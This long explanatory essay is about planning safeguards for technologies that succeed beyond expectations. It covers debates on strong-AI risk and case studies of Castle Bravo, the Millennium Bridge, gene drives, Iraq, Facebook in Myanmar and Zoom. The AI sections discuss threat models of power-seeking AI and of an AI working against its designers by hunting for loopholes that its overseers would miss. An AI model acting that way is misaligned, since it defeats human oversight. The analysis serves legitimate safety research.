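Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to assigning a dramatic scenario at least a 1% chance without argument and then using the size of the stakes to justify a policy. Thorstad, a philosopher, is criticising arguments about the far future, but the objection applies here too. Somebody else can invent a scenario that supports the opposite policy and give that 1% as well. Thorstad imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed stories about the future must be very unlikely, because they exclude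 one another, so anyone who gives one of them a substantial probability needs to argue for it.

In a comment on Thorstad's post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell says that people reasonably disagree about which claims need special support. He finds Thorstad's confidence that some developments are nearly impossible just as extravagant. A study described on the blog Slate Star Codex gives some support for distrusting such confidence. It asked people to estimate how many numbers were in the Boston phone book, using a range wide enough that they would be wrong only 2% of the time. They were wrong 40% of the time. If people are that overconfident about a phone book, they should hesitate to put the chance of very strong AI at one in a million.

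Overconfidence is a reason to widen a forecast, but it does not show which scenarios to add. The broad claim that AI may become much more capable than its designers planned for needs little extra argument, because it could come true in many ways. Thorstad's demand for argument is fair when applied to the more specific claim that AI will go from below human intelligence to superintelligence in hours and then acquire nanotechnology, because that requires several things to happen together.

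*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes the sort of argument Thorstad asks for. It breaks the case for a catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, including that powerful AI able to pursue goals will be feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build it, and that some of it will seek power over people. Carlsmith gave each claim a rough probability and got about 5% overall, then raised the estimate the following year. These are one person's judgements, but readers can see which claim they reject. The original estimate is fifty times Yudkowsky's 0.1%, and Carlsmith must think powerful AI is even more likely than the catastrophe, which can't happen without it.

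### People who distrust the argument itself

Supporters of the 2001 argument have suggested that many machine-learning researchers seem relaxed about AI because they mistake modest predictions for safe plans. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagrees and thinks many of these researchers are conservative about evidence. They doubt that abstract theoretical arguments can support strong conclusions without much direct data, so they never include catastrophe among the outcomes they weigh. Some will put its chance at 10% in a survey, but Violet Hour doubts that this number represents a settled belief.

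Violet Hour contrasts this with early advice on Covid-19. Many experts said there was no good evidence that masks worked, and did not recommend them as a precaution. This was a planning error, because they had considered that masks might help and could easily have acted on that possibility. A researcher who has never taken the dangerous outcome seriously is making a different mistake, if it is a mistake at all, and the example of toll bridges will not correct it.

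The researcher Ben Garfinkel, posting as bgarfinkel, observed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. One possible reason is that people may give a risk something like a 10% chance when they first hear of it, and study then lowers the estimate for risks that are easy to study, while estimates for the others stay high. If so, part of the concern about AI could reflect how little anyone can check.

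But the difficulty of checking abstract arguments is not evidence that AI is safe. Researchers who set those arguments aside still have to decide what their safeguards must withstand, and if they leave out strong AI, they give it no weight in the design. Violet Hour is probably right about why they do so, and right to suggest that more empirical arguments would be more likely to persuade them. These researchers could accept everything Yudkowsky says about planning and still see nothing to plan for, so the fourth premise is the main point of disagreement with them.

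### When the strong case is too hard

Yudkowsky told designers not to give up too soon on cautious assumptions, because these might be easier to meet than they expected. But he also warned about assumptions that make the problem impossible, and that warning applies to one in his own right-hand column, that a very stupid system could take off. He was not sure that any programming or training would give such a system safeguards that survived the process.

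Garrabrant is less hopeful about meeting the standard, because robustness to scale is very difficult to achieve. Developers may therefore have to rely on systems that lack it and be careful not to push them too far. Garrabrant asks only that they realise they are relying on such systems.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) thinks people confuse several reasons for assuming the worst, and that the right reply to "that's far-fetched" depends on which reason they have. If an AI is working against its designers, even an obscure loophole is dangerous, because the AI will look for it, and ten smart people checking its proposals will probably miss something. The process that trains the AI isn't looking for ways to cause harm, though it may happen to produce a dangerous system. In that case, designers should ask how common dangerous systems are among those it could produce,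 not just whether one is possible.

Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but they have another reason to assume the worst, which is that a method that works in that case will also work in easier ones. Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning in his tank bridge example. According to a comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, worst cases are also often much easier to think about than realistic ones. Shlegeris would keep a worst-case assumption until somebody shows that it makes the problem impossible.

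Another reason depends on where effort does the most good, and it doesn't always favor planning for the worst case. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe follows a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as safety research progresses. A little progress then helps most when the chance is 50%, about 25 times as much as when it is 1% or 99%. Shlegeris concludes that optimists should work on scenarios worse than they expect, and pessimists on better ones. Designers who think a takeoff within hours would be almost hopeless may therefore do more good by preparing for a slower one.

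Yudkowsky proposed a less demanding standard for commercial developers. A company that seriously believed its AI could eventually surpass people should add each structural safeguard one stage of development before the AI needed it. When teaching the AI what counts as Friendly, the company should do the 10% of the work that provides 90% of the benefit. A non-profit would be free to work two or more stages ahead.

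This is a sensible compromise if development proceeds in visible stages. But a hard takeoff might skip several of them, and Yudkowsky pointed out that its timing would depend on computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting itself, not on how far the safeguards had progressed. The less demanding standard therefore gives the least protection in the scenario he thought most likely.

### Which premises does the conclusion need?

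The argument can hold even if its first premise is false. If safeguards for strong AI do not suit weak AI, designers need two sets of safeguards. This takes more resources, but designers still have reason to build the set for strong AI.

Lacking the resources to design for a strong system would not make it safe to design for a weak one. Developers would have to keep the system weak or not build it, much as a bridge owner who cannot afford a stronger deck can turn heavy trucks away. Keeping the system weak works only if developers can tell how capable it is and can stop it from becoming more capable.

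The conclusion depends much more on the other two premises. If people could reliably correct a strong AI after it went wrong, developers could learn from their failures, as Niantic did with its servers. And if the chance of strong AI were negligible, there would be little reason to build safeguards against it. But neither premise requires nanotechnology or a takeoff within hours. They require only a substantial chance that AI will become able to do irreversible harm before its safeguards are ready. A developer can believe that while rejecting most of Yudkowsky's right-hand column as a forecast.

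## Which engineering and military projects did harm by working better than planned?

The problem of succeeding without enough preparation is older than AI. A hydrogen bomb, a footbridge and an invasion each achieved its main goal, then caused trouble that nobody had prepared for. Gene drives, which are genetic changes built to spread through a wild population, could also cause harm by working too well, but the evidence that they could spread too far comes from models.

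### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* gives the planners' estimate as 6 megatons and the actual yield as 15, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *66 years ago*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons.

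Bravo's extra energy came from its fuel. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40% of the lithium in the fuel was the isotope lithium-6. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers had wrongly treated as inert. A fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a free neutron. Tritium is a fusion fuel, so the bomb made far more fuel than the designers expected. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the risks of a particle collider, cites Bravo as a warning that experts can calculate carefully with an incomplete model.

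*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues that the size of the bomb was mostly not the reason the islanders suffered. Eleven days before the test, Los Alamos had cabled the scientists in charge an upper limit of about 15 megatons, which it did not expect but wanted them to allow for. The scientists' policy was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told staff to assume even more than 15 megatons when deciding how far away to keep aircraft. The planners had therefore made a conservative assumption about yield, and the actual yield did not exceed it.

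They were wrong about where the debris would go. In 1952 a 10.4-megaton test called Mike had left so little fallout that researchers could account for only about 5% of the debris. The rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere, where it would lose most of its radioactivity before it came down. For Bravo, the planners therefore treated the source of the fallout as a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. They then added three margins:

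- They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of 6.
- They included particles down to 70 micrometres across instead of 100, which doubled the size of the exclusion area.
- They widened the downwind sector by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

Bravo exploded on a reef and threw up about ten million tons of pulverised coral. The head of the cloud spread to about 100 miles across, and coarse radioactive grains fell from it within hours. The planners had applied all three margins to a predicted cloud column that was far too narrow.

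Kunkle and Ristvet think the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even if Bravo had produced only its expected yield. They point to Union, a 6.9-megaton test the following month, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes and still growing. The comparison is loose because Bravo's cloud was 75 miles wide at the same point, and Union was detonated on a barge, which reduced the coral in its cloud. Kunkle also worked at Los Alamos, and the argument makes the bomb's designers look less at fault. But when oceanographers mapped the fallout from a later 13.5-megaton test, the pattern fitted a very wide source in the stratosphere. The high yield probably made the contamination worse without being its main cause.

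The official Danger Area around the test site, which measured about 335 miles by 150, existed mainly to keep spies away. Officials moved its eastern edge west because the original line would have cut the people of Rongelap Atoll off from a neighbouring atoll where they fished and gathered breadfruit. For fallout, the task force relied on a separate wedge stretching 500 miles downwind, which was not allowed to include inhabited islands. The task force had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll as a precaution before Mike, but before Bravo it had a smaller budget and was reassured by Mike's missing fallout, so it tried to avoid evacuating anyone.

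Dangerous fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. Children played in the powder, and according to the National Security Archive the Americans did not evacuate the residents for two days. Rongelap became uninhabitable. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed island residents, a figure that appears to include the roughly 400 people of Ailuk. Commanders did not evacuate Ailuk, although two ships were available and the expected lifetime dose there was up to five times the limit for the task force's own staff. Among the Americans, *Castle Series, 1954* (Martin and Rowland, 1982) reports readings as high as 78 roentgens for 28 soldiers and airmen, against a limit of 3.9, and radiation burns on 37 people aboard two ships.

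A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, was fishing about 25 miles outside the Danger Area. Radar searches had missed it, and the task force learned from the press two weeks later that the boat's 23 crew members had been contaminated. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Some American doctors blamed his treatment, which included dozens of transfusions, more than the radiation, but he needed that treatment only because of the fallout.

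After Bravo, scientists began measuring fallout over the open sea, and those measurements produced the map that supports the wide-cloud explanation. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues* estimates that more than 100,000 people came that day, with up to 2,000 on the bridge at once. It swayed sideways so much that people had trouble keeping their balance. Limiting the number of people on the bridge did not solve the problem, and its managers closed it two days after it opened. The harm was mild compared with Bravo's, mainly alarm, expense and the loss of the bridge while engineers repaired it.

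The bridge could bear the crowd's weight, but the crowd's steps made it sway. Each step pushes the deck slightly to one side, and on a still deck the pushes of many walkers largely cancel out. When the deck moves, people adjust their steps to stay upright, and on average those adjustments push it further in the direction it is already going. The sway grows if walkers add energy faster than friction and other losses, known as damping, remove it.

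Pat Dallard and colleagues at Arup, the engineering firm that worked on the bridge, published a formula in 2001 for the number of walkers at which this happens:

N = 8πζfM / k

Here ζ is the damping ratio (damping as a share of the amount that would just prevent oscillation), f is the frequency of the sway in cycles per second, and M is the modal mass, roughly the mass that takes part in the sway. Each walker pushes with a force of k times the deck's sideways speed. Arup found in tests that k was about 300 newtons per metre per second.

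The formula comes from setting two forces equal. For each metre per second of speed at the middle of the span, damping resists the sway with a force of 4πζfM, and a crowd of N people spread evenly along the deck pushes with a force of kN/2. The crowd's force is halved because people near the ends, where the deck hardly moves, contribute little.

Suppose a footbridge has a modal mass of 200,000 kg, sways once a second and has a damping ratio of 1%. The critical number of pedestrians is then about 168, so sway dies away with 150 people on the bridge but builds up with 190. A trial with 80 volunteers would barely hint at the problem. Multiplying the damping by ten raises the critical number to about 1,680, whereas stronger steel makes no difference unless it also changes the mass or stiffness. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges*, a separate analysis that also predicts a critical number,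 closely matches full-scale tests on the bridge.

Researchers disagree about how walkers make a bridge sway. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* calls the effect synchronous lateral excitation, a name that suggests people fall into step. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) models walkers who each have a natural pace and whom the sway pulls into a common rhythm. In this model, the number of walkers needed to start the sway also rises in proportion to the damping. But *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* notes that some later measurements found no sign of people walking in step when the sway began, and proposes that they add to it simply by placing their feet to keep their balance. *Emergence of London Millennium Bridge Instability* (2021) treats falling into step as a result of the sway, and finds this consistent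 with observations on almost 30 bridges.

The balance explanation looks better because it accounts for sway that starts before people walk in step. Walkers who are out of step can make bridges with a range of natural frequencies sway, so an engineer who checks only whether a bridge sways at walking pace may approve an unsafe one.

Engineers could repair the bridge without settling this. Newland (2003), in *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge*, explains that the sway builds on itself only when damping is low, so engineers added more damping. Newland also mentions a 1993 paper describing the same kind of sway on another bridge of similar size, but few engineers knew about the effect.

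### Gene drives

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share. A drive built with the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the matching stretch of the partner chromosome in the animal's reproductive cells. If the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive, both chromosomes carry it and almost all the offspring inherit it. If the cell repairs the cut another way, it usually leaves a mutation that makes the gene resistant, meaning the drive can no longer cut it.

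Resistance had led some scientists to expect that drives would fail to invade wild populations, and a few implied that it could serve as a safeguard in experiments. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, tested that idea with a mathematical model. Let P be the chance that copying succeeds and f the reproductive success of a carrier compared with a wild animal. A carrier with one copy of the drive passes it to a share (1 + P)/2 of its offspring instead of a half, so a rare drive tends to spread if

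f × (1 + P) > 1.

If carrying the drive reduces an animal's reproductive success by 10%, f is 0.9. Even a very poor drive with P = 0.15 then passes the test, with a value of 1.035. Most reported drives have a P between 0.37 and 0.99.

A rare gene can still die out by chance, so Noble and colleagues also simulated small releases. With a P of 0.5 and a 10% reduction in fitness, releasing ten animals into a population of 500 almost guaranteed an invasion. In similar runs with 15 animals, the drive's share of the gene pool peaked at about 35% on average, and resistance overtook it too late to prevent the spread. The average peak stayed below 10% only when more than half of the gene copies were resistant before the release. In another simulation with five linked populations, one migrant every two generations was enough to make the drive almost certain to escape its first population.

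These results apply to drives that alter a population. Drives meant to shrink a population may die out locally before they escape. The model also leaves out much of the ecology that could slow a real drive. Noble and colleagues think most laboratory drives are unlikely to cause ecological changes. They worry more about a public backlash that could delay the use of gene drives against malaria.

Noble and colleagues recommend that laboratories use gene drives that cannot sustain themselves in the wild. One kind cuts only an artificial sequence that wild animals lack. Another, the split drive, keeps the gene for the cutting enzyme outside the part that copies itself. That gene is inherited normally, so it does not spread with the rest, and the drive stalls without it. For field trials, they call for local drives that exhaust themselves, which several groups had already proposed. In a daisy-chain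 drive, for example, each element boosts the inheritance of the next, but nothing boosts the first. As the first element disappears, the others lose their advantage one after another.

### Iraq

Serious American planning for a war in Iraq began in November 2001, according to a study from National Defense University Press. President Bush did not set up an office for postwar reconstruction until 20 January 2003, two months before the invasion. The final war plan, delivered four days later, still left the postwar parts unsettled, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Central Command was formally responsible for security in Iraq but acted as though someone else would handle it.

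The planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq prepared for some disasters, including large numbers of refugees and burning oil wells. The fear of fires was reasonable, since Iraqi troops had set Kuwait's wells alight in 1991. Instead, Baghdad fell in three weeks and the Iraqi state collapsed. Police left their posts, and looters stripped the ministries.

Senior people had seen that a quick victory could be dangerous, but this did not produce a workable plan for one. *Words of War*, a glossary of military terms from April 2003, explains "catastrophic success" as one end of the range of outcomes commanders prepared for, a collapse so fast that it would bring "a new host of problems". Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld used the phrase after Baghdad fell, saying that planners had recognised at least a chance of it. He later made it a chapter title in a memoir, and the notes to *Chapter 34* repeatedly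 cite a list of potential problems that he had drawn up in October 2002.

*On Point II*, the US Army's history, acknowledges that many people took the victory in Iraq for the end of the fighting. By late August, guerrillas had killed 65 American troops since Bush declared major combat over on 1 May. Some defence officials privately told The Washington Times (2003) that the security plan had been an utter failure, and a policy adviser said that the postwar briefings had never mentioned guerrilla attacks. Iraqis suffered far more than Americans did in the years of violence that followed. In 2005 the Pentagon responded by making stability operations a core military mission, with a priority comparable to combat.

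"Catastrophic success" is a generous description of the invasion of Iraq. A slower victory would have given the Americans more time to plan, but it would still have left them responsible for a country they were not ready to run. Some of the damage also came from later choices, such as disbanding the Iraqi army. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that planners should start from what they want after the war and work backwards to the forces and operations it requires. By that standard, the invasion was a successful early stage of a project that went badly overall.

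### Would a larger safety margin have helped?

| What the planners got wrong | Case | Would a larger margin have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the result | Bravo's yield | Yes, and the planners had one |
| How the harm would arise | Bravo's fallout, the Millennium Bridge | Only a margin that works whatever the cause |
| The product spreads by itself | Gene drives | Very little |
| What to do after succeeding | Iraq | Partly |

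Multiplying the expected load by ten, as Yudkowsky's bridge engineers do, suits the first row, where the planner understands how the harm would happen and is unsure only of the amount. Niantic's server shortage was an error about the amount.

When a planner has missed a mechanism, whether a safety margin helps depends on where it is added. Bravo's planners adjusted the inputs to a fallout model that was fundamentally wrong. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that extending the edges of the predicted danger zone by about 40 miles would have brought Rongelap inside it. Evacuating the nearest atolls, as the task force had done before Mike, could have protected people there even though nobody understood the fallout. On the Millennium Bridge, extra damping would have helped, but a deck ten times stronger might not have. The designers had little reason to pay for damping until they knew about the effect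 of walking crowds. They could still have tested the bridge with gradually larger crowds before opening day, with staff ready to clear it, and found the number of people at which the problem began.

The size of a release is a poor predictor of how far a self-spreading gene drive will go. If ten animals are enough to start an invasion, cutting a planned release from 1,000 to 100 provides almost no protection. Planners should instead assume that the drive will reach every population it could. For this reason, Noble and colleagues think self-propagating drives are best suited to projects such as malaria prevention, which already aim to affect a whole species. Projects with a more local aim need a drive that stops spreading by itself.

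More troops might have protected Baghdad's ministries and made it harder for guerrillas to organise. But they would have needed orders to do police work, and someone would have had to pay Iraqi civil servants and decide who governed. Extra soldiers could have given planners more time for those decisions, but the planners needed to make them before the invasion.

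## What happened when social networks outgrew their safeguards?

In 2015, Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar and about four reviewers who could read Burmese, the main local language. Some users were spreading hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Two years later, an army crackdown drove about 700,000 Rohingya from their homes. This looks like a case of underprepared success, but it differs from the Millennium Bridge because people had been warning Facebook about Myanmar since 2013, while few engineers knew about the effect that shook the bridge.

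### Facebook in Myanmar, year by year

Myanmar was one of the least connected countries in the world until 2013, when two foreign phone companies began competing with the state-owned one. The price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Phone companies attracted customers by letting them use Facebook without paying for data, and many people used no other site.

Most of the figures below come from Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), an investigation that drew on interviews with former content reviewers. The last count of reviewers comes from *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), a post by a Facebook policy manager. A dash means there is no figure for that year.

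| Year | Users | Reviewers who read Burmese | Warnings to Facebook | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.1% of the population was online | – | – | Clashes in Rakhine State killed scores of people and displaced 140,000, mostly Muslims |
| 2013 | – | – | A filmmaker, Aela Callan, met a Facebook vice president | Anti-Muslim riots in Meiktila killed more than 40 people |
| 2014 | – | 1 | A researcher, Matt Schissler, reported hate pages and fake accounts; the government also complained | Two men died in Mandalay in riots that followed a false rumour |
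| 2015 | 7.3 million | 2, then about 4 | Schissler and an entrepreneur, David Madden, gave talks at headquarters | Thousands of Rohingya fled by boat |
| 2016 | Nearly half the population had a mobile subscription | – | Activists kept reporting posts | The army attacked about 10 villages after militants raided border posts |
| 2017 | – | – | Local groups flagged messages inciting violence | About 700,000 Rohingya fled |
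| 2018 | 18 million | About 60 in June, 99 in November | A UN investigator said people had used Facebook to incite violence | – |

In 2015, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer for about every 1.8 million users. By November 2018, it had one for about every 200,000, based on the estimate of 20 million users in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). The shortage was therefore much worse when the company was getting its first detailed warnings.

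Reviewers mostly waited for users to report posts, and at first the reporting system was in English. Activists once complained for six weeks about a post that called an aid worker a traitor. A Facebook employee finally explained that the company had rejected their report because they had flagged the photograph instead of the comment above it. Software helped little, partly because most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a font that does not follow the international standard for encoding text. Reuters found that Facebook's translation feature had turned a call to kill Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow.

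Facebook got better at detecting hate speech in Myanmar once it invested in detection. According to Warofka, the company found 13% of the hate speech it acted on there in late 2017 before anyone reported it, and 63% by the third quarter of 2018. Those percentages exclude hate speech that both Facebook and its users missed. In August 2018, Reuters and researchers at Berkeley still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims, some up to six years old.

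### How much did Facebook contribute to the violence?

The UN sent a fact-finding mission to investigate the atrocities. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, spoke in March 2018 of the "determining role" of social media, Time reported. The mission was more restrained in its main report that autumn, calling the role of social media in spreading hate speech "significant", according to Opinio Juris' *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (2018). It also called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, but said independent investigators still needed to examine how far posts had led to violence.

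Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess the platform's human rights impact in Myanmar. BSR kept editorial control and interviewed 60 people in Myanmar as well as Facebook staff. Presenting the results for Facebook, Warofka wrote that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objects that news outlets took this as a confession, although the assessment gives a different picture. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) emphasises the country's weak rule of law, its inexperienced internet users and a minority who set out to abuse the platform.

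Facebook arguably gave people who wanted ethnic violence in Myanmar a far larger audience than they would otherwise have had. Amnesty International argues that the volume of anti-Rohingya content created a significant risk of violence, but how many attacks that content caused or worsened is unknown. Ethnic violence in Myanmar did not require Facebook, though, because the clashes of 2012 happened when almost nobody was online. The army also had its own reasons and means for attacking the Rohingya. It used Facebook too, and the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 to trace the army's part in spreading hatred.

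### Did Facebook fail to foresee the growth or fail to pay for it?

Facebook has some excuse for being unprepared in 2013. Its dominance in Myanmar was largely due to the phone companies, which cut prices and let people use Facebook without paying for data. The head of one of them, Telenor Myanmar, told Reuters that free access to Facebook was entirely Telenor's initiative and that Facebook "should be sending flowers to me". Few forecasters would have expected a country with so few phones to change so quickly.

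Facebook wanted rapid growth in poor countries. In August 2013, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a plan to bring billions more people online. By 2015, the company's safeguards were already inadequate for the users it had in Myanmar, and it could count those users rather than rely on a forecast. Their number rose about two and a half times over the next three years, well within the fivefold margin that Niantic allowed for Pokémon GO.

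The safeguards would also have been cheap to improve. An outside contractor did most of the reviewing in Kuala Lumpur, where reviewers earned about $850 to $1,000 a month. At $1,000 a month, 99 reviewers would cost about $1.2 million a year in wages. Even if offices, managers and software raised the cost tenfold, it would have been less than 0.1% of Facebook's 2017 net profit of $15.9 billion. Under the newsvendor rule, a planner should hire generously in this situation, because each unneeded reviewer wastes perhaps $12,000 a year, while having too few may leave calls for murder online.

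The warnings named Myanmar, so Facebook did not have to prepare for every country equally. This answers a possible defense, that the company operates almost everywhere and could not have known which country would have a crisis. Preparing 100 countries to the same standard would be a serious expense, perhaps $1.2 billion a year on the tenfold assumption, or about 7.5% of Facebook's 2017 profit.

The *lead time* of a safeguard is the time between noticing the need for it and having it in place. Zuckerberg told the US Senate in April 2018 that Facebook was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers, and it had 99 by early November, five years after Callan's warning. Recruitment took time, and the contractor had moved the work from Manila to Kuala Lumpur partly because Burmese speakers were easier to hire there. But if Facebook could build most of the team within months of deciding to, it could have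 done so before the 2017 crackdown.

It is harder to tell whether someone refused the money or nobody with a budget took the warnings seriously. Callan said the vice president she met did not connect her with anyone who could deal with the problem. The people he did put her in touch with included the team working to bring more people online. Madden thought his audience at headquarters took him seriously but was not sure what the company did afterwards. Whichever happened, a better forecast of user numbers would not have solved the problem. A rule tying the number of reviewers to the number of users might have helped, because it would not have depended on a warning reaching the right person. At the ratio it reached in late 2018, Facebook would have needed about 36 reviewers in 2015.

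That ratio may still be too low, since Facebook chose it under pressure and nobody has shown that it is adequate. Reviewers also need to be ready for a crisis, when dangerous posts may multiply while the number of users hardly changes.

### Was growth itself the problem?

A rival explanation is that the way Facebook ranks posts did the damage and the shortage of reviewers only made it worse. Facebook ranks posts partly by how likely people are to react to them. Hateful and frightening posts get strong reactions, so Facebook may show them to more people. On this view, Facebook would have spread hatred in Myanmar even if it had planned for the right number of users.

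The best-known evidence of the company's attitude is a memo that Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, sent to staff in June 2016. He wrote that connecting people might expose someone to bullies or help terrorists coordinate an attack, but that the company connected people anyway. He said the goal of connecting people justified all of the company's work on growth, including questionable practices for importing users' contacts. After BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018, Bosworth said he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it and had wanted to provoke a debate. Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it.

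The memo shows that a senior executive could imagine deadly misuse more than a year before the 2017 crackdown, but not that anyone decided to accept deaths in Myanmar. Its author's explanation may be true.

Facebook's internal research is better evidence about ranking and recommendations. In 2020, The Wall Street Journal described a 2016 presentation about extremist groups in Germany, which attributed 64% of joins to Facebook's recommendations. Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal documents in 2021. In one from August 2019, an employee wrote of compelling evidence that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement helped hate speech to flourish. Amnesty International (2022) uses Haugen's documents to argue that Facebook's algorithms promoted hatred of the Rohingya.

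Little of this research is about Myanmar, though. Facebook's most heavily criticised ranking change, which gave more weight to comments and shares between friends, came in January 2018, after most of the Rohingya had fled. Earlier versions of the feed also favoured posts that drew reactions, so ranking could still have contributed. But hatred of the Rohingya also appeared on Twitter, where more than 1,200 of the accounts that began following one human rights worker had been created between 27 and 31 August 2017, at the height of the crackdown. An analyst checked 564 of them and found that 62% were anti-Rohingya. The analyst's firm thought the accounts were mostly part of an orchestrated campaign, which suggests that organised users could spread hatred without much help from a ranking system.

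Haugen's documents also suggest that safeguards were underfunded. The New York Times reported that 87% of the budget for identifying misinformation went to the United States, although North Americans made up about 10% of daily users. Facebook said the figures were incomplete.

The two accounts lead to different remedies. As a rough model, suppose that the harm from hateful posts depends on how many people see them:

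views = number of posts × views per hour × hours online.

More reviewers and a reporting system in Burmese shorten the time a hateful post stays online, and changing the ranking reduces the views it gets per hour. If ranking makes the post spread ten times as fast, reviewers have to remove it in a tenth of the time to keep its audience the same size. Ranking can also increase the number of hateful posts, since people learn what gets attention.

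If the main problem is a lack of reviewers, a company can keep its product and delay growth until the safeguards are ready. If the main cause is ranking, the company has to change what the product rewards, which may reduce use. That costs much more than hiring 99 people, which may explain why companies prefer to blame a lack of reviewers. The evidence from Myanmar is strongest for the lack of reviewers, because their numbers are on record and the people who gave warnings have described them. But it does not rule out ranking as a cause, and a company can combine the remedies. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) identified 612 posts with actionable hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok during a year of monitoring, so hiring reviewers has not ended the problem.

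### Zoom in 2020

The video-call company Zoom really was surprised by its growth. In December 2019 it had at most about 10 million meeting participants a day, counting a person who joined three meetings three times. In March 2020, as countries locked down against Covid-19, it had more than 200 million, and in April it had 300 million. Zoom's audience grew twentyfold in three months, while Facebook's audience in Myanmar took three years to grow two and a half times.

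Zoom had built its product mainly for companies whose IT departments could choose suitable settings. Schools, families and churches had no such help. Strangers began breaking into meetings to shout abuse or show pornography, which became known as Zoombombing. On 1 April 2020, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologised and announced that the company would add no new features for 90 days while its engineers worked on security and privacy. Within days Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for many users, so hosts had to admit people to their meetings.

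The freeze is a good model for a company that outgrows its safeguards because it moves skilled people from expansion to repair. It worked partly because most of the harm was reversible, unlike the expulsion of the Rohingya, which Facebook could not undo. A school could hold the next day's lesson with a password.

But growth did not cause all of Zoom's failures. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that Zoom had misled users since at least 2016 by claiming to offer end-to-end encryption. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation can decrypt it, but Zoom held keys that could have let it access meetings. The Commission also alleged that Zoom had secretly installed software on Macs that bypassed a security check in Apple's browser. The pandemic exposed more people to these problems and led researchers and journalists to look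 more closely.

Zoom settled with the Commission in November 2020, and the settlement became final the following February. It requires a full security programme, security reviews of software updates and an outside assessment every two years. Zoom paid no fine. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement did nothing to compensate users.

### What courts have decided about harm to young users

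Thousands of American lawsuits accuse social media companies of designing products that addict children and damage their mental health. They mostly follow the rival account, in which the product itself does the harm, for legal as well as factual reasons. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act shields companies from responsibility for what their users post. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026), the lawyers in the first Los Angeles case therefore focused on features such as autoplay and endless feeds.

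That case and one in New Mexico reached verdicts a day apart in March 2026. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes the settlements that followed in Los Angeles. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) covers the second stage of the New Mexico case. Meta is the parent company of Facebook and Instagram.

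| Case | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, a woman who used the platforms as a child | In March a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million | Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would |
| New Mexico, first stage | In March a jury set penalties of $375 million for harm to children and concealment | Meta said it would appeal |
| New Mexico, second stage | In August a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change its products | Meta said it would appeal |
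| Suit by US states, tried in Oakland | In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every state | Settled without a verdict |
| Los Angeles, two teenagers | Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube had all settled by 2 November | Settled without a verdict |

The Los Angeles jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. Neither that verdict nor the settlements established how social media affects teenagers in general, and Meta maintains that teen mental health is too complex to link to a single app. The last settlement came after jury selection had begun, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026).

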